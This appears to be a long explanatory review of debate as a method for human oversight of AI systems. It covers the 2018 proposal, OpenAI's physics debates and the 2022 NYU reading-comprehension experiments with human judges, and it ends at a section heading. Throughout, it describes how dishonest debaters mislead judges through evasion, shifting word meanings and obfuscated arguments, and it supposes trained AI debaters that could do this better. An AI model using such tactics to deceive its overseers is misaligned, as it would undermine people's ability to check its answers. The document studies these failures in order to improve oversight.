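# Debate experiments with human judges for AI oversight

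## What a debate experiment tests and how it is scored

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less informed person, the judge, decides which answer is correct. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and several research groups have since tested it with human judges. Two experiments from 2022 found that reading the arguments did not make judges more accurate, but one from 2023, with longer debates and judges who could ask questions, found a benefit. Interpreting these conflicting results requires knowing what the experiments measure and what they compare it with.

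### The problem and the proposal

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgement. People compare answers, and training pushes the system towards the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when one is done well. In still harder tasks, the answers have flaws too subtle for people to notice, and the training signal goes wrong. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that training on such judgements produces models that merely sound truthful.

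A second AI system could point out the flaws. But its criticism may be wrong too, and the person may find it no easier to check than the answer. So the first system replies, and the two take turns until they reach a point the person can settle. In the 2018 version, both debaters see the question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then names one debater the winner, and the other loses.

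If both debaters are good, each picks the most damaging objection available, so a single exchange is evidence about all the exchanges they could have had. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only about the passport, not about other considerations such as beaches or flight prices.

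The mathematical version of the argument replaces the judge with a procedure *H* that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. A judge working alone computes *H(q)*, which covers the class of problems called P. A judge who can check an answer *x* from a single expert covers the larger class NP, written ∃*x* *H(q, x)*, meaning that some *x* passes the check. With an opponent, the formula becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H(q, x, y)*, meaning that some *x* passes the check whatever the opponent's reply *y*. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

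Counting primes shows how a weak judge can check a claim it could not verify alone. Suppose Alice states the number of primes below a billion. The judge cannot count them, but can require Alice to also give the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in two, Bob picks again, and after about thirty steps they disagree about a single number. The judge needs only some addition and subtraction, and a test of whether that number is prime.

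This result assumes that the judge is an algorithm and that the debaters can do a great deal of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) object in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest debater may need exponentially many steps. For human judges, the proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and they list ways it could fail. One is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. If the judge already believes a falsehood and one debater repeats it, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind.

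### Why the experiments need people

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes debate as an amplifier. It leads to better answers than judges could reach alone if they can follow arguments they could not have invented and change their minds when someone exposes a bias. If judges instead accept whatever flatters a prejudice, the debaters will learn to exploit it, and the answers will be worse. This suggests that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and backfires below it. Irving and Askell admit that the threshold is only an intuition, and nobody knows which side of it people are on. No theorem can settle that, and a test with an AI model as judge would measure the model's abilities rather than people's.

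In 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge, which makes the test a social science experiment. They also set out what a usable question needs. The experimenters must know the true answer, or they cannot score the result. The false answer must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, and neither should be able to write out a complete proof within the length limit. The judge must be able to check something, since no judge could settle a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw. The liar should not be detectable by tone of voice or slower replies, because an AI system might not show those signs.

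These demands conflict, and even a question that met them all would leave another difficulty. The claim being tested is about the *best* available strategies. If the experimenters recruit people who lie badly, the honest debaters will win because their opponents are weak, and that advantage will disappear once the liars improve. Practice and selection can make the debaters stronger, but as Irving and Askell concede, there might always be a better way of lying that nobody in the experiment found.

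### The basic experiment

The experiment usually starts with a question that has a known answer and two options, one correct and one incorrect. The experimenters assign the correct option to one debater, called the honest debater, and the incorrect option to the other, called the dishonest debater. The judge does not know which debater has which option. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct option, which is also the share of debates the honest debater wins.

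Assigning the sides departs from the original proposal, in which both debaters may defend the same answer and neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues still recommended assigning them in experiments. People are inclined to tell the truth, so without assigned sides there might be no lies to catch. And if the honest side can beat any liar, a system trained towards optimal play should become honest.

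The expertise gap is the difference between what the debaters know and what the judge knows or can check. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that they know more than the judge instead of thinking better. This is related to "sandwiching", a term Cotra (2021) introduced in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. In sandwiching, researchers pick a task on which a model's ability lies between that of a weaker and a stronger group of people, and look for a way to help the weaker group reach the stronger group's judgements. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered hard questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, and the researchers scored their answers against existing answer keys.

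Debate experiments with long texts create the gap either by limiting judges' reading time or by hiding the text from them. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges 90 seconds with the arguments and the whole story, which was typically about 5,000 words long. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges never saw the story, only the arguments and the short verbatim extracts (snippets) that the debaters chose to reveal. The snippets in one round could total at most 1.8% of an average story.

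A time limit lets the judge look up a suspicious claim in its context, but the gap in knowledge between judge and debaters then depends on how fast the judge reads. Bowman and colleagues, who allowed five minutes per story, had one participant who got 89% right without help, against 49% for the other four. They excluded that person from the results because the gap they wanted to study was missing. Hiding the passage from the judge avoids this problem. In 91% of debates in the 2023 experiment, judges began with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer, so they were close to guessing. However, a judge who can't see the passage can't check the text just before or after a snippet. Both designs withhold information from people who reason about as well as the debaters do, and it is an open question how far the findings apply when the debater is much smarter than the judge.

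### QuALITY and its hard questions

Both of these debate experiments drew their questions from QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 four-option multiple-choice questions about long texts. About three quarters of the questions concern fiction from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction, and the rest concern magazine articles and other nonfiction. Invented stories suit debate experiments because a judge can rarely guess the answer from general knowledge.

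Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, who read each text in full before writing questions on it. Two groups of readers then tested every question. Three to five people read the whole text without a time limit, and a question stayed in the dataset only if most of them agreed on an answer and found the question clear. Five others saw the question and its options first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to answer. If most of this second group got it wrong, the question went into the hard subset, which holds 3,360 questions, almost exactly half of the dataset.

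One of the hard questions is "How does Sara feel about the Chevrolet ad?" The options are that she sees it as a last chance to bond with her father, that she is sorry she reacted before watching all of it, that its glorification of the military upsets her, and that its token Mexican family frustrates her. The second option is correct. It describes how she felt on reflection, so a reader who found only her first reaction could easily choose a wrong answer. In a debate, one debater would defend the correct option and the other would defend a wrong one, usually the one that readers found most tempting.

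Because of how the questions were selected, "hard" here means hard for someone with 45 seconds. People who read without a time limit do well on the same questions. Pang and colleagues found that the majority answer of three new readers was correct on 89.1% of the hard questions and 93.5% of all questions. The judge therefore mostly lacks time with the text. This is convenient for an experiment, but it differs from a dispute about a subject like particle physics, where a judge may also lack the expertise to follow the arguments.

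### What to compare accuracy with

Judge accuracy means little unless we know how well the same judges would do without the debate. The lowest baseline is chance, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four, and the two are easy to confuse when comparing studies. In Bowman and colleagues' study, unaided participants scored 48.6% on QuALITY questions. That is nearly twice chance because the questions had four options, but it is about what guessing would get with two.

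The unaided baseline is judges' accuracy when they see no expert arguments. If the passage is hidden from judges, the baseline should be near chance. If they can read the passage for a limited time, the experimenters have to measure the baseline, because skimming improves accuracy somewhat.

Debaters supply evidence as well as arguments, and a well-chosen quotation may settle a question by itself. To separate the two, Parrish and colleagues ran one condition with only the passage and another with the passage and the quoted snippets but no arguments. If judges do as well without the arguments, the arguments have added nothing. Debate might also help only because the judge has a knowledgeable partner, with or without an opponent. Consultancy tests for this by giving the judge a single expert, who argues for the correct answer half of the time. A difference between debate and consultancy therefore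 suggests that having an opponent has an effect.

The upper benchmark is the accuracy of people with full access to the text. It falls short of 100% because some questions are ambiguous and some official answers are wrong. Michael and colleagues used only hard questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, but still estimated a ceiling of about 92.5% for their set, based on how often their own debaters doubted the official answer.

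How much hangs on the choice can be seen from two imaginary experiments with two-option questions. Every number in this table is invented.

| Condition (invented figures) | Experiment A | Experiment B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Unaided baseline | 55% | 78% |
| Snippets without arguments | 65% | 84% |
| Consultancy | 70% | 81% |
| Debate | 80% | 80% |
| Full access to the text | 92% | 92% |

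Judges of debates score 80% in both experiments. In Experiment A, that is 25 points above the score of unaided judges, which closes about two thirds of the gap between them and people who have read the text. Debate also beats consultancy and snippets alone, so one would call it a success. In Experiment B, judges of debates score only 2 points higher than unaided judges, and lower than judges who see the snippets without any arguments. A report that gave only "80%, against 50% by chance" would fit either experiment. The number of judgements matters too. With 100 in each condition, a gap as large as the 10 points between debate and consultancy in Experiment A would arise by chance about one time in ten, even if the two protocols were equally good.

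### Calibration

A lucky guess and a well-founded verdict count equally toward accuracy. The difference matters for supervision because a judge who knows when they are unsure can set those questions aside. In many experiments, judges therefore state their confidence along with each answer. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. A well-calibrated judge is right on about 70% of the questions they answer with 70% confidence. Researchers usually summarize calibration as calibration error, where lower is better. They group answers by stated confidence, take the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences. If a judge claims 90% confidence on fifty questions and gets forty of them right, that group is off by 10 points.

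Accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, using the AI assistant raised participants' accuracy on QuALITY from 48.6% to 76.8% and reduced their calibration error from 17 points to 7. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, accuracy also rose, from 57.2% to 75.4%, but calibration error doubled from 6 points to 12. Pooling the participants' votes did not eliminate the overconfidence. When the pooled answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was correct 88% of the time on QuALITY and 81% on MMLU.

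## First tests with people: images and physics questions, 2018–2020

### The hidden picture

For the first debates with a human judge, Irving and colleagues built a website where two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge saw only a blank background. One debater argued that the photograph showed a cat, and the other argued that it showed a dog. They could write to the judge and draw rectangles on the blank background. Each could also reveal one pixel per game, which was the only thing they could not lie about.

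Being able to reveal one pixel also helps the judge evaluate claims about others. If Alice falsely says that a spot is green, Bob can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge can assume she told the truth. In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice truthfully says the picture shows a cat and draws a small rectangle around its green eye. Bob can't admit that there is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass with a dog playing behind it. Alice answers that grass would leave some green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel that Bob can't explain away, and Alice reveals it.

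Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it "extremely difficult to lie" once people knew how to play, so the honest debater usually won. They did not report how many games they played or how often the judge was right, and left formal tests to later work. The accuracy figures in their paper, a rise from 59.4% to 88.9% on images of handwritten digits, come from a different experiment in which an image classifier judged and a search algorithm played both debaters.

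The game also suits debate unusually well, because everyone knows what a cat looks like and any dispute can end at a pixel the judge can see. Irving and colleagues conceded that someone could accept debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

### Debating physics puzzles

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI turned to questions that confuse judges even when no information is hidden from them. They took the questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a firm grasp of the concepts (*Writeup*, 2020). One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team had also tried debates about texts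 that the judge could see only in quotations, but they preferred physics because it forces the judge to deal with unfamiliar ideas.

The team had planned a conventional experiment. Debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and many online workers would judge the transcripts. The team would compare the workers' accuracy with the unaided baseline and with their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong.

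The team dropped this plan, partly because online workers hurried through the task. But even smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. The team concluded that the rules were at fault. They also concluded that a small statistical advantage over a baseline would be weak evidence about whether honesty has a fundamental advantage, so they set a target: judges should be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. To reach it, they ran debates mostly among themselves and their contractors, studied how the dishonest side avoided being caught, changed the rules and tried again.

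### How free-form debates failed

In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could avoid answering questions. In a debate about the floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the level would still stay the same if the ice's density were uneven. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides repeated their most persuasive points. Debate requires the honest side to keep the discussion on the weakest part of a false case, and it could not do so in this format.

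The team responded with structured debates. In each round, both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims, using no more than 250 characters, and then object to parts of each other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, so the dispute keeps getting narrower. The judge picks the winner of the last round, who wins the whole debate. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

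Narrowing the dispute made vague wording more useful to the dishonest side. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that when air escapes from a bubble in an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water spills over. "Its displacement" could mean the volume of ice below the waterline, which does increase, but the water level doesn't rise because the ice only fills space the air had taken up. It could also mean the volume of ice and air together, which would make the water spill over if it increased, but it doesn't. The debater uses whichever meaning helps defend the step being challenged. An honest debater has trouble explaining the switch in 250 characters to someone who has just learned the concept, and the judge can't punish every ambiguous statement because honest debaters make them too.

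The remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which step would be challenged. In the iceberg case, the honest debater asks whether "displacement" includes the air. Either answer makes one of the steps false, and if the opponent answers differently at different times, the judge can see the contradiction. In the idealised theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

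Because people can't be copied as AI systems can, the team either returned to the earlier point and replayed the debate when an answer came as a surprise, or put the question to a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point. Replaying requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep returning to earlier points.

By the end of 2020 the team had added more rules, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) lists several, along with the trick each was meant to prevent. A dishonest debater could make true claims that together gave a false impression, so the team let the honest debater dispute whether the claims supported the answer. Some debaters could return to the same question forever, so the team deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic. Debaters could also gain from overstating probabilities. If an event is 98% likely and the honest debater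 says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99%, the dishonest answer will look better 98% of the time. The team therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities instead of counting wins.

The researchers also changed how they selected judges. To qualify, a person had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. These criteria were meant to select careful thinkers who still needed the debate.

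### Obfuscated arguments

None of these rules dealt with an argument whose error the honest debater can't find. The problem had already come up in 2019, when Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that, without friction, they would squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use the Bernoulli principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the error.

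Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. In their simplest example, slightly simplified here, the question is whether a very large number *N* is prime, when *N* is in fact the product of two secret primes.

1. Both debaters run a fast test which shows that *N* is not prime. The test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them.
2. The dishonest debater nevertheless claims that *N* is prime. The smaller factor, if there is one, must lie somewhere between 2 and the square root of *N*. The debater picks a number *X* in that range and makes two claims: there is no factor below *X*, and there is no factor from *X* upwards.
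3. Exactly one of these claims is false. To know which, the honest debater would have to know where the factor is, so all they can do is guess.
4. The dishonest debater splits the chosen range again, and the honest debater guesses again. If each guess has an even chance, the probability that they are still on the trail of the error after twenty rounds is about one in a million.
5. The debate ends with a range small enough for the judge to check. It almost certainly contains no factor, so the dishonest debater's last claim is true and the dishonest debater wins.

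In the prime-counting game from the 2018 theory, Bob could always say which half contained the lie, because the theory assumed debaters had unlimited computing power. Here both debaters know the argument contains an error, but neither can find it.

Letting the honest debater say that an argument contains a mistake they can't locate doesn't solve the problem, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. A judge who trusts any argument in which nobody finds a flaw will accept obfuscated arguments, but one who distrusts long arguments whenever an opponent claims a hidden flaw will reject true ones. Checking a few steps doesn't help much, because nearly every step of the false argument is correct.

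Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably persuade a judge that a proof of the primality test is much easier to check than a search through every possible factor. They were more worried about physics, where they believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. In their method, the debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then defends that claim the same way. After enough repetitions, either the claim at issue happens to be true or the debater has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

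A physics expert may see the answer to a question at once through experience, but has to spell out every step for a layperson. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of their questions, each argument reached about thirty claims while still less than half complete. At the ends of the branches, the debaters' largest disagreement was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

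They concluded that debate can be trusted only if an argument is short enough to search for errors, or robust enough that a few errors wouldn't overturn it. If the debaters have limited computing power, the class of problems that debate can solve in theory shrinks from PSPACE to MA. MA is roughly what a judge could verify by checking a single expert's written proof with some random sampling, so most of the theoretical benefit of having an opponent is lost.

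### How much the physics debates show

These were small exploratory tests. Neither write-up estimates judge accuracy, so neither gives a figure to compare with those from later experiments. The evidence that obfuscated arguments are possible is stronger than the evidence that they would often win. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors in the physics arguments, the reply was "Not systematically". A physicist who hadn't seen the arguments before might have found some of the errors. But people may be poor at inventing obfuscated arguments, and an AI system trained to win could be much better at it.

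Michael and colleagues, who ran the 2023 debates about science fiction stories, did not find obfuscated arguments a significant problem. They point out that their debaters wrote freely instead of following a recursive structure, could quote the story as evidence, and had a judge who could ask questions. The OpenAI team also had a different purpose, choosing tricky questions to look for the limits of debate.

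Quotation is probably the most important of these differences. A story is short enough for the honest debater to search in full, and a quoted sentence can settle a point in a way that nothing in the physics debates could. The judge's questions are a weaker explanation. Michael and colleagues describe the OpenAI debates as having no judge interaction, but some of the early free-form debates did have it and still failed, mainly because of evasion. The absence of obfuscated arguments in 2023 also doesn't show that they would have failed, since the dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge.

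*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical reply. One debater, the prover, breaks the argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability and does not have to find the error. The prover must then show that one of those probabilities is too high or too low, and loses if neither side can locate a flaw. A true answer can win only if the prover can answer the smaller claims correctly and find a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the claims' probabilities change slightly. The protocol therefore rejects true answers supported only by fragile arguments.

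## The single-turn experiment of 2022

In April 2022, Parrish and colleagues at New York University published accuracy figures for a much simpler kind of debate than the physics ones. Each side wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and the judge could not ask questions. They hoped eventually to train language models to argue for competing answers and cite their evidence. The models of the time struggled with long texts, so the group first checked whether arguments by skilled human writers would help. Bowman (2022) writes in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* that his group's wider goal was for people to answer hard questions about a story reliably, without anyone taking the twenty minutes or so needed to read it.

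### Writing the arguments

The experiment paired each correct answer with one of QuALITY's three wrong options. A wrong option qualified if at least three of five hurried readers had chosen it, or if more than half of the people who read the whole text had named it the most tempting wrong answer. The group dropped any question that had no qualifying option.

After a paid trial, the group picked 14 freelance writers from 112 applicants to write the arguments. For each question, one writer defended one of the two options and a different writer defended the other. Each had access to the whole passage, wrote at most 500 characters, and attached one to three snippets of up to 250 characters each. Each writer defended correct and incorrect options about equally often. The group released a dataset of 2,944 arguments, covering both sides of 1,472 questions about 112 passages.

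Writers earned $18 per passage plus a bonus for every judge who chose their answer. The bonus was 10 cents if the answer was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because a convincing case for a wrong answer is harder to write. The group did not tell writers which option was correct until the feedback came in, though someone who had read the story could usually work it out. If about 70% of judges pick the correct option, a writer earns an average of 7 cents per judge for defending it and 15 cents for defending the wrong one. Writers therefore had good reason to argue well for wrong answers, which a test of debate needs, but less reason to work hard on arguments for correct ones.

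A later check suggests that the quality of the honest arguments was not much reduced. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reread all the arguments for four randomly chosen passages and scored each from 1 to 10, based on whether they could think of a better argument for the same side. The honest arguments averaged 7.5 and the dishonest ones 7.2, though the sample was small and the researchers rated it themselves.

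### What a judge saw

The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. To qualify, they had to score above 90% on a short reading test. A judge could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked, then started a 90-second timer that revealed the whole passage with the arguments and snippets. Clicking on a snippet took the judge to its place in the passage. When the time ran out, everything disappeared except the question and its options, and the judge had 30 more seconds to answer. Judges earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents for a correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

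Parrish and colleagues print one example in full. It uses *Spaceman on a Spree* (Reynolds, 1963), a story about Si Pond, the world's only trained space pilot, who retires and goes to celebrate at a Manhattan hotel. The question is what clearly showed Si's humbleness. The correct option is his failure to realise that people in the hotel's Kudos Room, a bar known for its famous guests, would consider him a celebrity. The incorrect option is his quaint behaviour at the banquet where his employers gave him a gold watch.

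According to the honest argument, Si is humbled to be sitting in a place he had dreamed about, taken aback when a woman at the bar recognises him, and as star-struck by her as she is by him. In its three snippets, he sips his drink, stammers when she notices his space pin, and asks her to call him Si. According to the dishonest argument, Si's profession valued prestige and a high standard of living, but he cared for neither and wanted only enough money for life's necessities. Its snippets come from the opening pages, including one in which Si would have preferred "something a bit more tangible" than a watch.

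All six snippets are genuine, and the dishonest argument is hard to dismiss without the rest of the story. Three paragraphs after the line about the watch, Si accepts it while "grinning inwardly" because his employers can no longer make him fly, which is closer to triumph than to humility. He isn't indifferent to prestige either, since he carefully pins on his space badge before going out, on the theory that a bit of prestige can't hurt. The honest writer also missed what is probably the best evidence that Si doesn't consider himself a celebrity. When he enters the bar, he looks around for celebrities and is disappointed to find none.

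A judge who clicked on the watch snippet would have been taken to within a few lines of the grin and, given enough time, might have noticed it. In a debate with replies, the honest debater could have quoted it. Here neither writer could respond to the other, so the judge had to find whatever both had left out. Some of these questions are also open to interpretation. In this example, the badge counts against the dishonest argument, but it doesn't make Si look especially humble either, and a reader could reasonably complain that neither option "clearly" shows humility.

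### Three conditions

To find out what the arguments contributed, Parrish and colleagues varied what appeared when the timer started.

- In the passage-only condition, the judge saw the story and nothing else. This is the unaided baseline.
- In the snippet condition, the judge saw the story and the snippets that the writers had attached to each option.
- In the argument condition, the judge saw the story, the snippets and both arguments.

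In each condition, three people judged each question, and nobody judged the same question twice. The researchers randomised and balanced the order in which judges moved between conditions. This matters because judges differed a great deal in accuracy, and those who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others.

About one task in ten was an attention check. In the conditions with snippets, for example, the researchers paired the wrong option with an argument or snippets from an unrelated question, so that anyone making an effort could see the mismatch. They barred the 6.2% of workers who got fewer than 60% of these checks right. Median accuracy on the checks was 88.9%, so most judges were evidently trying.

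### Snippets helped and arguments did not

Judges were most accurate in the snippet condition, less accurate in the argument condition, and least accurate with the passage alone. The order was the same whether the researchers counted the questions that all three judges got right or those that at least two did.

The paper shows the overall results in a chart and doesn't state overall percentages. It does give percentages for three groups of questions, according to how the wrong option had qualified:

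| How the wrong option qualified | Passage only | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By both criteria | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Only because hurried readers chose it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Only because full readers found it most tempting | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The top row covers only about half of the questions, but the table as a whole gives a range for the overall results. Adding snippets to the passage raised overall accuracy by 5 to 8 points, and adding the arguments as well then lowered it by 2 or 3 points. Parrish and colleagues report no significance test for either comparison and conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. It is hard to say whether the small drop is real, because judgements by the same person or about the same question are not independent.

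The bottom row is surprising because hurried readers chose these wrong options less often when Pang and colleagues tested the questions. One would therefore expect judges with only the passage to do better on them, but they did worse. Parrish and colleagues had also expected better results and found no compelling explanation. They doubt that these options were simply easier to argue for, because the gap appears in all three conditions.

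Bowman puts the accuracy of readers with no time limit at about 90%. Even in the best condition, the snippets closed perhaps only a quarter to a third of the accuracy gap between skimming a story and reading it in full.

### Whether judges used the arguments

Response times suggest that many judges read the arguments quickly at best, which would have limited how much the arguments could help. The median judge answered after 69 seconds with the passage alone, 54 seconds with snippets, and 57 seconds with snippets and arguments. Two full-length arguments total 1,000 characters, which most people need more than half a minute to read, yet adding arguments to the snippets raised the median by only three seconds. Judges must have skimmed the arguments, skipped them, or read them instead of the passage and snippets.

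The evidence is mixed for the most obvious explanation, that judges had too little time. At their maximum lengths, the arguments and snippets for one question totaled about 400 words, which would take a typical reader more than 90 seconds, not counting any time spent on the story. While the writers were still at work, a separate group of 55 pilot judges tried different limits. The first was 60 seconds, and several judges complained that they couldn't read the arguments in that time. Raising the limit to 90 seconds for some questions improved accuracy only very slightly, and people did slightly worse at 120 seconds than at 90. Longer limits helped most in the passage-only condition, where there were no arguments to read. In the main experiment, most judges answered before the timer ran out, and judges who took longer on average were no more accurate.

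This makes it unlikely that another half minute would have made the arguments useful. Ten minutes might have, since a judge can't carefully check an argument against a 5,000-word story in two. People who work through many tasks for a few cents each may also settle into a pace that a longer limit doesn't change. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that 120 seconds may still have been too short.

The researchers also paid judges who had completed at least ten tasks in each condition to describe their strategies, and 91 did. Fifty-one said they used the arguments. Twenty-one said they ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading, and the other 19 gave answers that fit neither group. Judges who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate in both conditions that included snippets, but accuracy did not differ significantly between judges who said they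 read the arguments and those who did not.

So the 21 sceptics' mistrust alone can't explain the result, because the judges who did use the arguments did no better. People's accounts of their own strategies are not very reliable, and the judges who reported reading the evidence may have been more careful in general. Still, the survey and the accuracy figures both indicate that the snippets, but not the arguments, were worth reading.

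Judges tended to favor options supported by longer arguments and more snippets. In the argument condition, judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an option for every ten extra words in its argument, relative to how often judges chose that option with the passage alone. Honest and dishonest arguments did not differ significantly in length, so the preference for longer arguments could only add noise to the verdicts. For each extra snippet, judges were 2.8 points more likely to choose its option in the snippet condition and 4.2 points more likely in the argument condition. A debater could exploit both tendencies even with a false argument.

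Judges didn't get better at using the arguments with practice. Their accuracy rose by about four points between their first ten tasks and their last ten, but it rose by a similar amount in every condition, including the one with no arguments. The researchers also looked for words that distinguished winning arguments from losing ones, or correct arguments from incorrect ones, and found no clear pattern.

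### The snippets were already part of a debate

Parrish and colleagues treat the snippet condition as a baseline, which is reasonable if the aim is to isolate the effect of the written arguments. But this condition still includes an element of debate, because the snippets give the judge evidence for both sides. Two people with opposite assignments chose them, each hoping to win a bonus, and the judge saw each set next to the option it supported. In the example about Si, a judge without the written arguments still has three quotations picked to show a man who is modest in a glamorous bar, and three picked to show a man who cares little for money or honours.

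The meaning of the null result depends on whether the snippets count as part of the debate. In the original proposal, debaters can reveal evidence, as with the single pixel in the hidden-photograph game. If the snippets count, the fair comparison is between the argument condition and the passage alone. On that comparison debate helped, but only by 2 to 4 points overall, and judges would have gained more from the snippets without the arguments.

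The experiment doesn't show that competition between the writers produced the benefit, because it had no condition in which a neutral reader chose the snippets or only one side supplied them. Any pointers to relevant passages in a long story would save the judge some searching, which fits well with the drop in median time from 69 to 54 seconds. A single honest assistant might have helped as much. The opposing choices may also have protected judges from a one-sided selection, but the data can't separate these possibilities.

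The experiment showed that the writers' explanations did not help judges beyond the evidence the writers had selected. This result is awkward for debate, because a judge needs the argument as well as the quotation when the meaning of the evidence is in dispute. Many of the QuALITY questions ask for an interpretation of a character or a motive, and one would expect explanations to help with these questions if they help with any.

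### How the researchers read the result

Parrish and colleagues thought explanations would probably help people with some tasks under some conditions, and did not regard their study as strong evidence against debate in general. They were more worried by the judges' mistrust, which raised the question of whether a method that deliberately gives people misleading information is misguided. They answered that question-answering systems already mislead people, and may do more harm if nobody warns users that an explanation could be false. Still, some judges ignored the arguments altogether, which the researchers called an unintended consequence of their design.

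Bowman took the result as "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is difficult to use in practice. He wrote that single-turn debate would need an extremely careful judge, which the time limit ruled out.

One reader objected that if high-quality arguments exist for both answers, the question must be poor. Bowman replied that in most cases one of the two arguments was quite misleading, and that people with unlimited time usually answered correctly without any arguments. The reply works for the dataset as a whole but less well for questions like the one about Si. The researchers who later reread the sample of arguments also felt that some interpretive questions were somewhat debatable.

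Barnes, who had worked on the physics debates, described a related problem from her team's debates about stories. When the dispute was about whether a text implied something, the debaters often didn't know why they believed it did. Their impression came from style, word choice and general expectations, and they couldn't trace it to particular lines. Sometimes the evidence was also spread over many quotations that each proved little, so an honest debater had to estimate how much each one added and whether they merely repeated each other. Such a case is difficult to present in only three snippets. Even so, Barnes guessed that the main limitation of the new experiment was that the debates were too shallow.

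The correct and incorrect arguments were independent of each other, so neither included a rebuttal of the other. Parrish and colleagues suggested that the strength of debate might lie in counter-arguments that expose flaws in the opposing argument, in which case a single turn would never be enough. Christiano commented under Bowman's post that he strongly suspected debates with more turns could handle these questions, although they might have to get quite complicated. He wrote that if they could not, he would have to substantially revise his view of debate or of human reasoning.

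## The two-turn experiment of 2022

In October 2022, Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments to their existing debates to test whether rebuttals would help. Bowman described this as a quick follow-up to find out whether fuller debates on the same task were likely to work. The group also replaced the online workers with a small set of selected judges, gave them more time, and let them decline to answer.

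### Writing the counter-arguments

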